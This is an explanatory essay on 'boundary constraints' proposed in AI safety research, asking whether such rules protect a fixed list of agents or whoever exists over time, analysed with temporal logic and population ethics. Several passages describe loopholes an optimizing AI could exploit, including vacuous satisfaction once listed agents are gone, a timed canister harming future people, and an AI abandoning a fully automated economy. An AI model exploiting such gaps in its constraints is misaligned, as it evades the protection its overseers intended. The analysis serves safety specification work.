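# Fixed lists and moving descriptions: which agents a boundary constraint protects over time

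## What does a boundary constraint protect, and when are the protected agents counted?

A boundary constraint is a rule that forbids an optimizer from breaching the boundary of any protected agent, no matter what it would gain. An optimizer here is any system or person that searches for the action that scores best on its objective within the rules as written. Boundary constraints come from AI safety research, where a few writers hoped to make a very capable AI system tolerably safe by forbidding it from intruding into people's bodies and minds, without first having to teach it everything people care about.

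A constraint's protected set is the group of agents it covers at a given time. After the constraint is issued, some people die and others are born, and any agents that are programs may be copied or merged. The rule-maker can fix the list of protected agents at the start or let the constraint apply to whoever exists at each moment. The two versions protect the same agents at first but can end up protecting entirely different ones.

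### The inside, the outside and the permitted channels

"Boundary" here has the technical sense given in Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border, each of which separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera (V) are the inside. The passive boundary (P) is the part of the edge that the surroundings mostly control, which amounts to perception. The active boundary (A) is the part that the viscera mostly control, which amounts to action. The environment (E) is everything else. In a person, the eye and the hand are examples of the permitted channels, since light affects the brain through the eye and the brain affects the world through the hand.

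The mathematical tool behind this is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two other sets in a probabilistic model. Someone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about one of those two sets by observing the other.

Critch's boundary is an approximate, directed Markov blanket: approximate because real skins and minds leak, directed because perception runs inward and action runs outward. He also measures the leak. Inward leakage, which he names infiltration, is at each step the conditional mutual information

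I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next moment. In words, it is how much the surroundings add to a prediction of the agent's next inner state and next action, for someone who already knows its present inner state, action and perception. An average or a maximum over time then gives one figure for a whole history. Outward leakage, or exfiltration, has a mirror-image formula.

The last part of Critch's definition requires a decision rule that predicts the agent's next inner state and action from V, A and P alone. If the rule predicts perfectly, infiltration is zero. When something does break in, the description "she acts on what she perceives and thinks" is no longer fully accurate. The rule must also produce actions that keep the whole arrangement going, so persistence over time is part of what makes something a bounded system.

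A breach is an interference across an agent's boundary that the constraint forbids, so some crossings are not breaches. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, who open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then something has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, offered a more precise test in the discussion under Chris Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). On his account, an act pierces an agent's boundary if it makes the abstract model of the agent predict worse than it would have without the act. Ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, since hearing is a normal channel, but enclosing someone's house in concrete probably does. Destroying all of a person's food sources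 almost surely does not, and neither does withholding a cure, because an omission has no counterfactual impact. He regards advertising and superhuman persuasion as a weak point of the whole concept.

Anyone who writes a boundary constraint has to state whether killing an agent counts as a breach, and by which means, because deaths are one of the two ordinary ways a population changes. Lakin's *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) distinguishes an injection of harmless saline, which violates an agent's boundary but leaves it in existence, from an injection of poison, which destroys the agent's capacity to have a boundary. Lakin thinks preventing the second is more important.

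### Why forbid breaches at all?

Lakin's case is the simplest. A bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, and a mind keeps its integrity only while it can resist manipulation. If someone could specify a minimal membrane for each agent that humanity values, preserving those membranes would keep the agents largely safe. He claims only that this would provide bare minimum safety, which doesn't require anyone's life to go well.

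Critch wants something that outsiders can check. Preferences are idiosyncratic and change, whereas mutual information and causation mean roughly the same thing to everyone, so very different parties could agree on whether a boundary has held. He also conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, but he calls this speculation and has no theorem yet.

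Davidad's reason is strategic. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes a "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which holds that people can find a set of understandable features of finite world histories such that catastrophe is very unlikely if all the features stay near zero. He hopes boundary violations supply such features. Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) reproduces Davidad's analogy that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, and you can check this without understanding music. In the same way, forbidding harm looks easier than specifying the good.

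The proposal has obvious gaps, several of which its proponents admit. One commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes an AI system that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although nothing has crossed anyone's skin. Lakin answers that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft, which stretches the concept a long way. Davidad would add a few constructive goals, such as clean water, to the prohibitions. This seems the more honest repair, and it means accepting that a boundary constraint is only one part of a safety specification.

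A goal ranks outcomes, and an optimizer will trade one thing against another to reach a higher-ranked outcome. A constraint rules out some actions before the ranking starts. Suppose that breaking into one person's mind would stop an attacker from breaking into two others. An optimizer with the goal "as few breaches as possible" would break in, but a boundary constraint forbids it. In the same comment thread, Lakin considered minimizing net violations but backed away because it comes so close to utilitarianism. A constraint also assigns no value to the existence of agents, so it gives no reason to create anyone, and a world with fewer agents satisfies it just as well. An optimizer may be able to exploit this.

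### What the proposals say about timing

Critch's definition specifies when the history of the world starts, but not when the living systems in it are counted. The formalism takes one system as given and describes it over time. It has no variable for the number of systems and no event representing the appearance of a new one.

The nearest thing to a timing word comes from Davidad. In a comment of January 2023, which Lakin's compilation quotes, he names as his favourite target for an AI system to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". What does "existing" mean there? It could mean the beings alive as he wrote, or those alive when the system starts work, or those alive at whatever moment the system is defending someone. English allows all three and the sentence does not choose. (It also says "defend", which is a goal and asks the system to stop third parties. His later formulations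 put the boundary condition on the system's own plans.)

Those later formulations drop the adjective. Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) describes keeping superhuman capabilities in a box and extracting only plans that solve bounded tasks over finite time horizons and verifiably do not violate "the natural boundaries of humans". He does not specify which humans, or as of when. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between the two men, Davidad agrees that he chiefly means the boundaries around moral patients, namely humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants and perhaps institutions. He still does not say as of what date the members of these groups are counted. A commenter asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, but nobody replied.

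Lakin's wording gives some support to both a fixed list and a moving description. *Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, 2024) lists three conditions for piercing "any existing membrane": a threat, a collision with it, and a failed defence. "Existing" must mean existing at the time of the attack, but Lakin is explaining how breaches happen, not drafting a rule. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) refers to the safety of "particular agents (and potential moral patients)". "Particular" suggests a list of individuals. "Potential moral patients" might include the unborn, though it more likely refers to things whose moral status is in doubt.

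One probable reason for the gap is that Davidad had short periods in mind. *Safety First* describes him as optimistic about finding conditions that ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, and warns that relying on them for decades could be risky. His 2023 list includes a shutdown timer, so that people can change course periodically. Nearly every human alive at the end of a few weeks was alive at the start, and each new specification could include an updated list, although Davidad does not mention using the timer this way. This reasoning is weaker for software, which someone can copy in seconds, and it fails if a temporary rule stays in force because nobody replaces it.

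### Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee

In a small world that illustrates the ambiguity, Ann, Ben and Cal exist on the day someone issues the rule "do not breach any agent's boundary". Killing an agent by crossing its boundary is a breach, but a death from old age is not.

A snapshot specification protects the agents that exist when the rule is issued. If those are Ann, Ben and Cal, the rule still refers only to them fifty years later. Under a tracking specification, the rule protects whichever agents exist at a given time. The specifications differ in whether "agent" picks out individuals once or continues to apply as a description, and this difference can be stated exactly in logic.

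Now let time run.

- Dee is born ten years later. The tracking specification covers her and the snapshot does not. Does she have any claim to be covered?
- Someone copies Ann. Two agents now have Ann's memories and habits, and each answers to her name. Which of them is on the list, if either is?
- Ben and Cal merge by mutual consent into one agent, somewhat as the paramecia might have done had they never separated. Has the rule lost two of its beneficiaries, or one, or none?

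Neither specification answers the second and third questions as it stands. The snapshot needs an account of what makes a later agent Ann. The tracking specification can count the agents present at the time, but then copying raises the number of protected agents and merging lowers it, and somebody may control both processes.

### Following one agent, or finding all of them

The two readings also place different requirements on a world model, the representation of the world that an optimizer, or whoever checks its plans, uses to evaluate what an action would do.

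With a snapshot, people need to identify Ann, Ben and Cal only once, at the start, and they can do that by hand and check each other's work. After that, the model must be able to locate Ann in any later situation. Critch's definition helps somewhat, because a decision rule that goes on fitting the same system over an interval is evidence that the system has persisted. A long illness or a slow replacement of parts will make that test less reliable, and the test fails if Ann is copied, because one rule then fits two systems equally well.

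Tracking requires a model that can detect every agent present at each moment, including agents no human has ever looked at. It depends much less on identifying agents over time, but measuring infiltration means comparing one moment with the next, so even a tracking rule has to match each agent with its own state one step later. The hard part is deciding which agents to include. Critch's examples run from cells to nations, so a detector that looks only for boundaries will report Ann, her liver cells, her household and her country, and a further test is needed to determine which of these count. That question has to be settled again for every new kind of thing that turns up under a tracking rule, but only once for a snapshot.

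Abram Demski (2023) argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that Markov blankets can do neither job, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses a causal graph whose nodes are the physical properties of small regions of space and time. A blanket is a set of these nodes. You can draw one around an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path, but agents respond to what they perceive. In the version that Lakin recorded in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on a stimulus. A blanket around both landing places includes some empty air, while a blanket around only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper loses it when it jumps. Waiting to see which way it went does not help, because a blanket is a property of the model before the nodes are given values. You could instead build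 a model with one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, but that model already contains the grasshopper as an object, so the blanket did not help to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this uses too narrow a notion of a blanket. A blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent given its value, such as "the temperature at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin now is", and need not be a set of nodes. Demski partly agreed and added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate nicely to a causal model. But he pointed out that if the blanket no longer comes from the causal graph, it is hard to recover the distinction between input and output, which Critch wanted a directed blanket to provide. Others in the thread suggested blankets that move, or a higher-level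 causal model defined on top of the physical one. Lakin reports that three other alignment researchers disagreed with the original criticism, and he removed it from his own exposition after Demski's update.

Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the approach leaves out something about the agent's location. His repair works if one can say what "the skin, wherever it now is" refers to. For a snapshot, that phrase has to keep meaning "Ann's skin" over time, while for tracking it has to mean "the skin of each agent there is", with no names in it. The blanket measures interference once something else has located the agent, and the choice between a fixed list and a moving description is a choice about how to locate it.

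The boundaries of living agents are harder to locate than the grasshopper example suggests. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property in living agents "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". A shifting boundary makes an agent harder to re-identify. Detection is also harder when the boundary is not unique, because two competent detectors could list different agents in the same room.

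Even a date of issue may not settle which agents are on the list. Davidad says in the dialogue that the current formalism uses a single global clock, which he calls clearly inadequate, and that he would prefer an ordering based only on which events can causally precede which. Under that ordering, an agent far away may come into existence neither before nor after the rule is issued. The period in which this can happen is far too short to notice for people in one town, but it lasts minutes for an agent that someone switches on several light-minutes away. A snapshot then needs a further convention to determine whether such an agent is on the list.

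## How do the two readings differ in logic?

Suppose a country orders its security service to guard "the president" at all times. Ruiz is president on the day of the order, and she loses the next election to Shah. If the order is about Ruiz, the guards stay with her after she leaves office, and Shah gets none. If it is about whoever holds the office, the guards leave Ruiz for Shah on the day Shah takes over. Philosophers call a reading about a particular individual *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and a reading about whoever fits a description *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Until the election, both readings require the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from watching the guards which reading they were following.

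A snapshot specification is a de re rule about agents, and a tracking specification is a de dicto one.

### Where the lookup happens

Logicians express the difference through scope, meaning the position of a term relative to a word like "always" or "knows". A convenient notation comes from Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021), who borrow an assignment operator from the logic of computer programs. The operator [x := a] looks up what the term a refers to at that moment and stores the result in the variable x, which keeps it from then on. With □ for "at every time from now on", the two orders to the guards are:

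- de re: [x := the president] □ Guarded(x)
- de dicto: □ Guarded(the president)

In the de re order the lookup happens once, before "always" takes effect. In the de dicto order it happens again at every moment.

Cohen and colleagues apply the operator to knowledge, where the two readings also differ. Suppose an observer cannot tell two situations apart. In one, the name a refers to object 1, and only object 1 has property P. In the other, a refers to object 2, and only object 2 has P. The observer knows that a has P, because this is true in both situations, but does not know of object 1 that it has P. Similarly, an inspector of a boundary constraint could certify every morning that all protected agents are safe without knowing whether Ann is one of them.

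### Rigid names

Whether a rule is de re or de dicto depends on scope, and using a name or a description does not settle which it is. Scope is separate from the property of terms that the philosopher Saul Kripke called rigidity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, a rigid designator picks out the same object in every possible world in which that object exists, and never picks out anything else. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus seen in the evening, is rigid. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus, but if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, it might have picked out Mars. The contrast also applies across times. On a night when a comet outshines Venus, the description picks out the comet, while "Hesperus" still refers to Venus.

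Rigidity is a property of a term, while scope depends on where the term stands in the sentence. Cohen and colleagues can express the claim that a term c is rigid in a formula. Adapted from knowledge to time, it is [x := c] □ [y := c] x = y, which means that whatever c refers to now is also what c refers to at every later time. If c is rigid, it makes no difference whether the lookup happens before or after "always", so "Ann must always be safe" is the same rule under either scope. Scope matters only for terms whose reference can change. A rule therefore tracks changes in reference only if it contains a non-rigid description that is looked up afresh inside "always". A description looked up at the start gives a snapshot, as does a list of names anywhere in the sentence.

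A drafter can also get a snapshot without names or early lookup by putting a date in the description. Once that day has passed, "the agents alive on 1 January 2030" always picks out the same group. But a term can be rigid over time without being rigid across possible histories. If someone issues the rule in 2028, the list will never change after the stated day, but who is on it depends on what happens in the two years before. A drafter who wants a true snapshot should use the date of issue or an earlier one.

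Rigid names also raise the unsettled question of whether a name still refers to its bearer when the bearer is gone. On one account, "Ben" has no referent in a situation where Ben doesn't exist, while on another, which the philosopher Nathan Salmon calls obstinate rigidity, it still refers to Ben. Kripke wrote passages that favour each account and, according to the encyclopedia, deliberately avoided deciding between them. The choice matters for a boundary constraint if someone tampers with a dead man's stored brain scan, or with the saved file of a program that nobody is running. A rule can count this as a breach against that agent only if the agent's name still refers to it.

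### Three formulas

The formulas below belong to temporal logic, which in its modal style goes back to Arthur Prior's work in the 1950s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999). V(x) means that something is breaching x (this V is unrelated to Critch's V for the viscera). The sign ¬ means "not". The box □ means "now and at every later time". The quantifier ∀x means "for every agent x that exists at the moment in question", and that moment depends on whether ∀x stands before or after a box.

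- Snapshot: ∀x □¬V(x). Take each agent that exists now. At no time from now on does anything breach that agent.
- Tracking: □∀x ¬V(x). Go to any time from now on and take each agent that exists then. Nothing is breaching that agent at that time.
- Cumulative: □∀x □¬V(x). Go to any time from now on and take each agent that exists then. Nothing breaches that agent at that time or at any later one.

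Ann exists on the day of issue, and Dee is born ten years later. If someone breaches Ann in year 5, all three formulas are false. If someone breaches Dee in year 12, the snapshot formula remains true, because ∀x comes before the box and so ranges only over Ann, Ben and Cal. The tracking and cumulative formulas are false, because their quantifiers come after the box and so range over Dee in year 12.

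The cumulative formula is the snapshot formula with a box in front, so it requires the snapshot rule to hold from every moment onward. It implies each of the other two formulas. It is stronger than tracking when V allows a breach against an agent that no longer exists. If only existing agents can suffer a breach, tracking already rules out every breach that the cumulative formula rules out.

This problem also affects ordinary killing. Suppose the model divides time into steps, and an attacker kills Ann between step 6 and step 7. At step 6 she exists and nobody has touched her. At step 7 she no longer exists, so ∀x no longer ranges over her. A careless definition of V makes it false of Ann at step 6, and then the tracking formula is true of a history that contains a murder. The cumulative and snapshot formulas still cover Ann at step 7 and can catch the murder, provided V can be true of someone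 who doesn't exist. A cleaner repair is to make V look one step ahead, so that V(Ann) is already true at step 6 if an attack is about to kill her. Critch's measure of leakage already looks ahead in this way.

### Births, deaths and the Barcan formula

Two much-studied formulas of modal logic state exactly when the order of ∀x and □ matters. The Barcan formula, which takes its name from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, is

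∀x□φ → □∀xφ

where φ stands for any condition on x and the arrow means "if … then". With ¬V(x) for φ, it reads: if the snapshot rule holds, the tracking rule holds. The converse Barcan formula, □∀xφ → ∀x□φ, reads: if the tracking rule holds, the snapshot rule holds. If both were laws of logic, nobody would need to choose between the specifications.

Both are laws when the same individuals exist at all times. Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, derive the temporal Barcan formula for such constant domains. Suppose that everyone who exists now will satisfy φ at all later times. At any later time, it will be true that this was once so. Everyone who exists at that later time already existed when it was so, and therefore satisfies φ. Dee's birth breaks the derivation because she did not exist at the earlier time. If no one ever breaches the constraint against Ann, Ben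 or Cal, but someone breaches it against Dee in year 12, the left side of the Barcan formula is true and the right side is false.

The converse fails when individuals can vanish. For example, if φ is "x exists", it is trivially true that at every time, everyone who exists at that time exists, but it does not follow that everyone who exists now will always exist. If φ is ¬V(x), the converse fails only if someone who has vanished is breached, as when Ben's stored brain scan is tampered with. A single birth is therefore enough to let the snapshot reading hold while the tracking reading fails, but a death does the reverse only if a breach can affect the dead.

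The standard models for these logics use Kripke frames, which are collections of states with arrows from each state to those that can follow it. Gadducci and Trotta (2021), in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics*, describe a version in which each state has two domains, an outer one containing everything it makes sense to talk about in that state and an inner one containing what actually exists in it. Logicians usually require that the outer domain never shrink from one state to the next, so when Ben dies he leaves the inner domain but stays in the outer one. If the quantifiers range over the outer domain, the converse Barcan formula then holds automatically. Gadducci and Trotta object that this requirement is strong and poorly motivated, for both philosophy and applications. A rule-maker who adopted it would be settling the status of the dead by a modelling convention.

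### One fixed domain and a flag

A logic can keep its domain constant and still represent births. The computer scientist André Platzer uses such a logic to prove safety properties of traffic in which cars join and leave the road. Its quantifier can range over all cars, including those that nobody has built yet, and each car i has a marker E(i) that is 1 if the car exists and 0 if it doesn't. Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) calls this marker the "createdness flag". Creating a car means changing its flag to 1. One of the axioms, ∀x[α]φ → [α]∀xφ, has the shape of the Barcan formula, where [α] means "after every possible run of the program α". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on temporal logic associates constant domains with eternalist quantification, and contrasts this with presentist quantification, which ranges over what exists at the time.

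Carried over to agents, the flag changes where the ambiguity sits. With a constant domain, ∀x and □ can trade places freely. What matters is whether the test for existence stands outside the box or inside it:

- Snapshot: ∀x (E(x) → □¬V(x)). If x exists now, nothing ever breaches x.
- Tracking: ∀x □(E(x) → ¬V(x)). At every time, if x exists then, nothing is breaching x.

With no flag at all, ∀x □¬V(x) covers Dee before her birth, along with everyone who will never be born.

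Platzer's guarantee about cars in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) is a tracking rule. The theorem states that if all existing cars start from compatible positions and speeds, then after any run of the controller all existing cars are in different places. He restricts it to existing cars because one "cannot really say what happens with cars that do not yet exist". When the model allows new arrivals, it also requires that a new car join only at a position and speed compatible with every car already there, so that none appears suddenly in front of a fast one. Without some limit of this kind, no controller could guarantee this result. A tracking rule for agents has the same weakness, since newcomers may arrive when a breach is already under way or unavoidable, whereas the snapshot rule needs no assumption about arrivals.

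### Existing at one time, being an agent at another

A rule that protects "agents" covers x only if x exists and x is an agent, and these two conditions can be tested at different times. The quantifier has so far ranged only over agents, which hides the difference in timing. To separate the conditions, let ∀x range over everything that exists at a moment, including stones and embryos, and let A(x) mean "x is an agent". This gives four rules. The last three columns of the table show who is protected in year 40 if Ann stopped being an agent in year 30, an embryo that existed when the rule was issued has grown up, and Dee was born in year 10.

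| Rule | x must exist | x must be an agent | Ann | The former embryo | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (A(x) → □¬V(x)) | at issue | at issue | yes | no | no |
| ∀x □(A(x) → ¬V(x)) | at issue | at the time of the breach | no | yes | no |
| □∀x (A(x) → ¬V(x)) | at the time of the breach | at the time of the breach | no | yes | yes |
| □∀x (A(x) → □¬V(x)) | at some time up to the breach | at that same time | yes | yes | yes |

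The top row is the snapshot, the third is tracking, and the bottom row is the cumulative specification. The second row, which a drafter could easily write by accident, is a hybrid in which the list of things is fixed but the test for agency is not.

Ann could stop being an agent without a breach if she fell ill, or if she took years of ordinary spoken advice, all of it welcome, until she made no decisions of her own. Cutting into her brain would be a breach while she is still an agent, and all four rules forbid it (given a V that looks ahead). After enough illness or advice, nobody can fit to her the kind of decision rule that Critch's definition requires. From then on, tracking permits anyone to do anything to her body. The snapshot still protects her because it depends only on whether she was an agent on the day of issue, and she was.

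The cumulative specification, in the bottom row, combines the advantages of the others, but it needs both tracking's detector and the snapshot's means of following individuals. It differs from tracking even if only things that exist can suffer a breach, because it still protects living individuals who no longer count as agents.

The use of the word "agent" may also change. Kripke pointed out that a rigid term, as we use it, refers to the same thing in every situation we describe, whatever the people in that situation call it. Many philosophers extend rigidity to general terms like "tiger", and "agent" could work the same way. If everyone in year 40 uses "agent" only for humans, A(x) still has the meaning it had when the rule was issued, and Ann's software colleagues are still agents in that sense. Officials who apply the rule in year 40 may disagree.

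### When one agent can become two, or none

Every formula so far assumes that a variable can keep referring to Ann from one moment to the next, and the use of names rests on the same assumption. According to the encyclopedia's entry on rigid designators, rigidity over time commits us to identity over time. That commitment causes trouble in systems whose parts can split and fuse. Gadducci and Trotta give a minimal example with two states that alternate forever and an item that appears in only one of them. The system could be destroying and recreating one item, or reusing a label for a series of different ones. With a fixed universal domain, it has to be the same item each time. Such a domain also can't represent copying, because each thing has at most one future self. Platzer's flag would register a copy of Ann as a new object, with nothing to connect it to her.

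A solution goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who denied that the same individual exists in different possible worlds and replaced identity with a counterpart relation. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, apply this to systems that change over time. Each state has its own local population, and a relation between one state and the next specifies which later items are the continuations of which earlier ones. An item with no counterpart in the next state has disappeared. An item with two has split, and two items with one counterpart between them have merged. An item that is nobody's counterpart is new. Their states are graphs, with nodes and edges, but agents can stand in for the nodes:

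- Step 0: Ann, Ben and Cal exist.
- Step 1: Ann has two counterparts. Ben and Cal share one. Dee has appeared and is nobody's counterpart.
- Step 2: Dee has a counterpart. Nobody else from step 1 does.

Gadducci and colleagues' logic can describe cases that rigid names rule out, such as a coming merger. Their formula for this is x ≠ y ∧ ◇(x = y), where ∧ means "and" and ◇ means "at some time from now on". Ben and Cal satisfy it at step 0. No pair could satisfy it with rigid names over a fixed domain, because two rigid names that name different things now will always name different things.

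The gain in expression forces a choice that ordinary temporal logic never has to make. What does "always φ" mean for someone with several counterparts, or none? Gadducci and colleagues define □φ so that it is true of Ann if, after any number of steps, *some* counterpart of hers satisfies φ. They also introduce a second family of operators, which requires φ of *every* counterpart. At the scale of one step, Oφ requires that some counterpart at the next step satisfy φ, while Aφ requires it of all of them and is true if there are none. Over the whole future, the every-counterpart "always" is true of Ann if, after any number of steps, all the counterparts she then has satisfy φ. (Their notation for it is φ T false.)

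Suppose Ann dies of old age and nobody ever breached her boundary. On the some-counterpart reading, □¬V(Ann) is false, because after her death there is no counterpart for ¬V to be true of. On the every-counterpart reading, it is true. The some-counterpart reading is therefore stricter in this case. If Ann instead splits into several copies, the every-counterpart reading is stricter, because it requires all the copies to stay unbreached, while the some-counterpart reading requires only one unbreached copy at each step.

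In ordinary temporal logic "always φ" and "never not-φ" are equivalent, and textbooks often define one through the other. They are not equivalent here, because Gadducci and colleagues' □φ requires a counterpart to exist, while ¬◇¬φ requires only that every counterpart, if there are any, satisfy φ. The equivalence returns if each individual has exactly one counterpart at every step, so that individuals can be born or merge but cannot die or be copied. Two drafts that look like paraphrases, "Ann shall always be free of breaches" and "nobody shall ever breach Ann", can therefore become different rules when Ann dies. Gadducci and colleagues checked these results with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and remark that negation in this setting can be particularly counterintuitive.

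A boundary constraint has to use the every-counterpart operator. On the some-counterpart reading, the snapshot rule would count a death from natural causes as a violation, and the only way to comply would be to keep Ann, Ben and Cal in existence for ever. That would make the rule a very demanding goal about outcomes. Merely listing Ann would make her survival a condition of the rule, because the some-counterpart operator requires every individual already picked out to have a counterpart in the next state, whether or not the rest of the formula mentions them. For example, in a world whose only member has no counterpart at the next step, "there is a next step" is true, but "there is someone such that there is a next step" is false. Gadducci and colleagues mention a variant that applies this requirement only to the individuals a formula goes on to use, but set it aside for ease of presentation.

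The tracking rule avoids these difficulties. In □∀x ¬V(x) the quantifier is inside the box, so the rule applies at each step to the population at that step. Apart from any one-step matching inside V, it never requires following an individual from one step to another, so the two kinds of "always" give the same result. The cumulative rule has a second box after its quantifier, so it has the same difficulties as the snapshot rule.

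The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Quinn (1978) objected to replacing identity with counterparts, because if the person around tomorrow is only someone similar and suitably connected to you, the promise that she will be there does not comfort you. The logic takes the counterpart relation as an input, so it does not settle whether a counterpart deserves Ann's protection, which is a question about persons. Earlier logics for changing graphs avoided this question; Gadducci and colleagues describe the proposals of that period as all favouring universal domains.

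### Rules that nobody is left to break

At step 2 in the example, Ann, Ben and Cal have no counterparts. If nothing breached them or their continuations earlier, the snapshot rule is now permanently true. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a statement about every member of a group is true because the group has no members. Even if Dee is one of a billion agents at that point, an optimizer could breach them all without violating the rule. This follows from the every-counterpart operator, and no rewording of V removes it.

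Tracking can become vacuous too, but only when no agents exist, since ∀x ¬V(x) is then true. A history in which nobody breaches anyone, the last agent dies of old age and no more agents appear satisfies □∀x ¬V(x) throughout. The same is true if many people remain alive but none of them still fits A(x). Fixed domains don't prevent this, because every createdness flag can be 0 at once. Kripke frames don't prevent it either. Gadducci and Trotta's definition requires a non-empty outer domain, but the inner domain of existing things may still be empty.

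To exclude cases in which there are no agents, a drafter would have to add an existence claim such as □∃x A(x), "at every time there is at least one agent". This would require the world to turn out a certain way, which a boundary constraint was meant to avoid. A single surviving agent would also be enough to satisfy the added claim.

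## Do agents who do not yet exist have a claim to be covered?

Suppose an optimizer buries a canister under a field today, with a timer set to release a virus in a hundred years that will infect everyone living nearby. Everyone now alive will be dead by then, so all the victims will be people who do not yet exist. The infection is a breach because it crosses their skin and cell membranes. A snapshot specification issued today permits the burial because none of the victims is on its list. A tracking specification forbids the burial because it will cover whoever is alive in a hundred years, and the canister will breach their boundaries.

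Most people will think the snapshot gives the wrong answer here. But some philosophers hold that people who do not yet exist have no claims on anyone, or far weaker claims than existing people have, and a well-known argument seems to support this view. The dispute belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist.

### Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism

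Presentism is the view that only people who exist at the time of a choice count. The canister's victims do not exist today, so a presentist sees no reason on their behalf not to bury it. If the choice is the issuing of the rule, presentism favours a snapshot, which covers only those who exist at that time. But a presentist who chooses again next year must count the people born in between. The view therefore leads to a rolling snapshot, updated at each choice, and a rule that is updated this way may not stay stable.

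Necessitarianism counts the people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. A child due next week will be born whether or not anyone buries the canister, so a necessitarian would add that child to the list. They would add few others, because small events determine who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that a split-second delay before conception would probably let a different sperm reach the egg, and so produce a different person. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that if existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, the only people we can make better off seem to be those who already exist, and maybe those who will exist very soon. In practice, necessitarianism therefore favours a fixed list of those who exist now and those due within a few months. Software may be an exception, since a program due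 to start from a stored file could start whatever else happens.

*The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people* (Arrhenius 2003) describes a related view called "comparativism". It compares outcomes two at a time and treats the welfare of people who exist in both outcomes differently from that of people who exist in only one. A drafter could not turn this into a protected set, because the same person would be in the set for one comparison and outside it for another.

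Actualism counts everyone who does or will in fact exist. It favours covering newcomers, since someone born in ninety years will be just as actual as Ann. But who becomes actual depends on the choice. Suppose the burial would change who is born over the next century. If the optimizer decides against it, the people it would have infected never exist, so a strict actualist has no objection to the burial on their behalf. The objection arises only if the optimizer goes ahead. Caspar Hare argues in *Voices from Another World* (2007) that moral actualism is false.

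Tracking avoids this difficulty if the optimizer checks each plan against the people who would exist under that plan. If it buried the canister, some of those people would be infected, so the rule excludes that plan even if they never exist.

### Parfit's non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how an act can be bad for people who would never have existed without it. The encyclopedia describes his best-known case, in which a community can either deplete its natural resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, though still worth living.

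1. Who a person is depends on the particular egg and sperm that person came from.
2. The two policies would lead people to conceive children at different times and with different partners. After two centuries, they would have produced entirely different populations.
3. Someone who lives badly after depletion would therefore never have existed under conservation.
4. Her life is worth living, so depletion has not left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
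5. The same is true of everyone else who lives badly because of depletion, and the policy benefits the people who live earlier.
6. An act is bad only if it is bad for someone.
7. So choosing depletion was not bad.

Few people can accept the argument's conclusion. In David Velleman's version, in *Persons in Prospect*, people in the twenty-second century read by candlelight because we were wasteful, and have to acknowledge that we could not have saved anything for *them*. Parfit rejected the sixth step. Woollard reports in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* that Parfit wanted to replace principles about what is bad for particular people with an impersonal principle of beneficence, which lets us compare how well lives go without asking whose lives they are. David Boonin accepts the conclusion.

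The same argument seems to apply to the canister. If burying it changes who is born, everyone it infects owes their existence to the burial. Does a tracking rule then protect people who have nothing to complain about?

### Better for whoever is there

Hare's proposal still holds that what matters is how people fare, but ties this less closely to particular people. According to the summary on his web page, we should sometimes ask how things would have gone for whoever would have occupied your place, even if that individual never comes into existence. An outcome is *de re* better for someone if that same individual fares better in it. It is *de dicto* better for "the couple's child" if whoever is their child in that outcome fares better than whoever would otherwise have been their child.

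Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, retells Hare's main example. Tess, a safety officer, makes people wear seat belts, and a year later injuries in car accidents are less severe. A critic objects that accidents depend on split-second timing. Had Tess banned belts instead, most of last year's victims would have left home a few seconds earlier, because they had no belt to fasten, and would not have been in an accident. The critic concludes that she made things worse for them. Hare answers that her job was to make things better for the accident victims, whoever they turned out to be, and that she did so.

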